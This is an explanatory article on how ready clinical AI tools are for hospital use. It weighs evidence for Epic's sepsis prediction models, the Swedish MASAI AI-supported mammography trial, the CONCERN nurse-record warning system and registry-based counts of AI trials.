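Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get treatment early. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data in the hospital record, and hundreds of US hospitals turned it on. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

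Epic had developed and checked its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. In the best-known outside test, in 2021, University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 adult hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figure. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

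In 1,000 such stays, about 66 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 181 patients, 22 with sepsis and 159 without, and would miss the other 44 cases. Doctors would give most of those 22 patients timely antibiotics anyway, leaving about five whom the model could help. Staff would have to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of those five, even if they ignored repeat alerts.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a threshold too low for most staff and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases. The AUC measures performance across all thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have improved it. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These are the same five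 in every 1,000, and finding them would be a real benefit if staff could pick them out from the other alerts.

Another Michigan evaluation, of 77,000 adults, found that the model's timing was also a problem. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had been tested or treated for sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). By then, doctors already suspected sepsis, so a warning added little.

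#### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, while the second is a more flexible model trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had just switched to it.

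The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own results. It was still fairly accurate (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, so it relies less on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases. The published rates imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 patients:

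| Per 1,000 patients | Original, Michigan | Revised, Michigan | Revised, Oregon | Revised, Emory (Atlanta) | Revised, MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 66 | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Flagged | 181 | 190 | 150 | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 22 | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 159 | 165 | 110 | 60 | 40 |
| Sepsis missed | 44 | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |

At Michigan, the revised model would burden staff about as much as the original did but catch a larger share of sepsis cases. The two Michigan columns are not strictly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently. The newer study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and when they are included, the model caught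 only about 42% of cases.

The table counts each flagged patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If every high score set off an alert, only one in every 21 to 35 alerts would be followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this does not make the alerts more accurate. A preprint from June 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the revised model when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. A hospital that sees only the 0.86 figure could badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

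Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, so it cannot show whether the revised model saves lives. Even so, Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model, four years after the Michigan test. Three rival systems have higher reported accuracy, though they were tested on different patients, so a hospital that uses the model supplied with its record software may not have the best one available.

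The problem goes beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* finds that Epic's models, including those for deterioration, readmission and missed appointments, performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in Epic's own. Epic told Vaidya that most of these tests examined first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. Both points are reasonable, but the first-generation models were also in routine use.

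### AI-supported mammography

Breast screening in Sweden is a much better case for trusting a tool already in use. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and breast radiologists are in short supply. The randomised MASAI trial compared this practice with AI-supported reading in 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

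*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers. These are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening, and they tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

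| | AI-supported | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, but the interval-cancer result does not establish this.

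Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case AI led to earlier treatment. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to make the woman ill, and finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, though about half of those 23 were high-grade, the more worrying kind. Results from the women's next screening would help show how many cancers AI had only found earlier. Neither paper reports deaths from breast cancer.

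Swedish health authorities began introducing AI-supported mammography before the trial's main result, on interval cancers, was published. In May 2025, eight months before that result appeared, Sjödin (2025) listed regions that were due to introduce it, including Skåne, Värmland and Halland. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that many regions had already started. Denmark's Capital Region has also introduced AI in its screening programme (Vejborg, 2026, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*).

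The Swedish regions had good reasons to go ahead, since the findings on cancer detection and workload were already public. But their decision could not be evidence about interval cancers, because nobody knew that result yet. Mammography is also unusual in having AI in routine use. According to Karolinska Institutet (2026), a self-reported national map listed about 200 AI projects in Swedish healthcare in spring 2026, but most AI support was still limited to studies.

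### A warning system based on nurses' records

The CONCERN system has strong trial evidence but is used far less than Epic's sepsis model. CONCERN looks for signs of worry in how nurses keep records. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may check vital signs more often than scheduled, or add a comment to a reading. The software combines patterns like these into a warning that the rest of the team can see.

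In the CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems and followed 60,893 hospital stays over a year. At any given point in their stay, patients in units with the CONCERN system had a 36% lower risk of dying (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Their stays were about a tenth shorter, and their risk of sepsis was slightly lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, perhaps because staff noticed deterioration and acted sooner.

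This is a very large effect for a warning system. Staff knew whether their unit had the system, and 74 randomised units provide much less independent information than 60,893 individually randomised patients would, so a second trial elsewhere would be valuable. The evidence of benefit is still far better than any published for Epic's sepsis model, which runs in hundreds of hospitals.

Both systems detect when staff suspect a problem. This weakened Epic's original model because it often warned doctors about something they already suspected. CONCERN can alert a doctor to a nurse's worry that the doctor does not yet share, which may be why it helped.

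This trial was outside the scope of the intensive-care review by Berkhout and colleagues, so their count of late-stage studies omits some of the best evidence on AI for hospital patients at risk of deterioration.

### What the trials show together

These three tools are not a representative sample. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) has a broader scope, drawing on 8,532 AI studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026.

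| Stage | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on past data | 3,259 | 38% |
| Silent evaluation | 1,802 | 21% |
| Trial of AI that advises staff | 3,368 | 39% |
| Later stages | 103 | 1% |

In 59% of the studies, the AI did not influence patients' care, so those studies could not show whether it helped anyone. Only 30.5% of all the studies were randomised. The median enrolment was 193 people, which is enough to reveal practical problems but usually too few to detect a change in deaths or serious illness.

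Much of the difference between the 39% in advisory trials and the 2% of intensive-care papers that reached a working unit probably comes from their different sources. Researchers are more likely to register a study that involves current patients than one that compares algorithms on a public dataset.

The labels are another reason for caution, because language models assigned them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified most of the AI studies, a second model reviewed the doubtful ones, and people checked those that remained unclear. Claude then sorted the studies by stage, specialty and other features. The main text doesn't report checking these labels against human coding, and some of the results look wrong. Ear, nose and throat medicine comes first with 1,994 studies, ahead of cancer with 1,295, which is hard to believe. Rokach also counts 184 studies of systems that can adjust treatment semi-autonomously,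 although only 103 studies were placed in all the later stages combined. The broad split between stages may still be about right, but small differences in the figures mean little.

The registry shows what researchers plan to study but doesn't show what they find. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 completed trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. The main result was favourable in 70 of them (81%). The AI improved the outcome in 65 of these trials and was no worse than the alternative in the other five.

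This success rate is weak evidence about AI in general. In 46 of the trials (54%), the main outcome was a measure of diagnosis, such as how many growths a doctor found during a colonoscopy. Four research groups or companies ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials. Most of the trials overall (63%) took place at only one centre each, where enthusiastic staff may get better results than others would.

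Han and colleagues also warn of publication bias, because disappointing trials are less likely to be published. If another 40 trials had unfavourable results and were never published, the success rate would be 56%. Nobody knows how many such trials exist, but Maru found that most completed machine-learning studies had not disclosed their results within three years, so many failures could be missing.

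AI did not reliably save time either. Of the 52 trials that measured how long the work took, 18 found it was faster with AI, 13 found it was slower and 21 found no clear difference. All five radiology trials that measured time found that AI saved it, but only two of the 32 gastroenterology trials did. The review does not cover the CONCERN results, the main MASAI result, the scribe trials or the Penda trial, which came out later, so its findings on outcomes are already out of date.

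### Why readiness depends on the hospital and the date

A tool can be ready in one hospital and not in another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's revised model, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

A tool's performance can also depend on which patients a hospital treats. Epic's original sepsis model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model was therefore least reliable in some of the hospitals that most needed its warnings. Wong and colleagues found that the revised version was also weaker at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres.

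Other benefits depend on how a hospital already works. AI-supported mammography reduced the number of readings by 44% in Sweden because two radiologists normally read each scan there. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so there is no routine second reading to remove. The software might still help American radiologists find more cancers, but that would need to be tested separately.

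A tool can also stop being ready even if it hasn't changed. Michigan Medicine reports that when COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped across 24 US hospitals, even though they had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. The patients had changed, and an alert threshold that had been tolerable before could now overwhelm staff. CONCERN might be vulnerable to changes in nurses' record-keeping. If a hospital cut back on it or let software do more of it, the patterns that the system relies on could weaken or disappear.

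Updates raise the opposite problem, since they change a tool after it has been tested. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A newer version may well be better, but a clinic that installs it relies on results from an older one. The same is true of language-model tools such as Penda's.

### Testing a tool by using it

Some developers and researchers argue that use should come before proof, because nobody can see how staff respond to a tool until they use it, and a company may replace the model before the results of a conventional trial are available.

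Rosenthal and colleagues make the most developed version of this argument. They call the usual approach linear, because a team trains a model, freezes it and then deploys it. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which training, use and monitoring continue together. A hospital would track readmissions, the time doctors spend on each note, expert reviews of the AI's output and users' comments, and use the results to improve the system. They count the staff, the screen design and the training as part of the system, along with the model, because all of them affect what happens to patients.

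A hospital could introduce an AI tool in stages, starting with a few low-risk uses and extending it only if the results meet a set standard. Some early-stage drug trials have taken a similar approach for more than 30 years, using results from the first patients to decide which treatment the next ones should receive. Researchers fix the rules for these changes in advance, so they can learn as they go without abandoning the trial.

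This is a good argument for testing tools in real clinics, especially for note-writing and other work that varies from one user to the next. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the argument is weaker for more predictable tasks such as reading images, and that the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgery or where no human checks the output. Hospitals would also have to pay for the monitoring, and those that rent a closed model from a company may be unable to retrain it.

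Monitoring alone also can't show that the tool caused a change in outcomes. Rosenthal and colleagues say that dynamic deployment can run inside a trial with a control group or without one, but having a control group gives much stronger evidence of cause. A hospital that can't give a tool to every ward at once could introduce it to wards in random order, as UW Health did with clinicians in its scribe trial.

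The Epic model shows why it helps to set up this comparison at the start. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently on the same patients, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off. The alerts may also have affected the data used to judge them. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and a doctor who receives an alert is more likely to order both, so a false alarm could be recorded as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which suggests the distortion was small, but a comparison group without alerts would have been a better safeguard.

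A hospital can learn from years of use whether a tool works, but only if someone measures the results. Hundreds of hospitals ran Epic's original model, but without a comparison group, their combined experience could not show whether the model saved lives.

### What a stage count can contribute

A stage count is most useful for ruling tools out. If nobody has tested a model outside the data used to build it, a hospital does not have enough evidence to use it on patients. So the 936 newer intensive-care studies at level 4 or below did not show that their models were ready, however high their reported accuracy. The count can also help funders see which kind of test a field most needs next.

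A high stage is much weaker evidence. The readiness level reflects whether a clinical trial took place, not whether the tool helped, so a trial that found more deaths would receive the same level 8 as CONCERN's. The level assigned to a paper can also differ greatly from the tool's actual use, as with CHARTwatch. The 2021 Michigan study would normally be at level 5, although hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's model.

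To judge whether a tool is ready, a hospital needs to know which version researchers tested, how similar their patients were to its own, how many false alarms staff had to handle and what happened to the patients, as well as the tool's stage. It also needs a date for checking again. For a sepsis warning, a sensible first step would be to run the current version for a few months without showing staff its alerts, and count how many patients it flags before doctors have started treatment.
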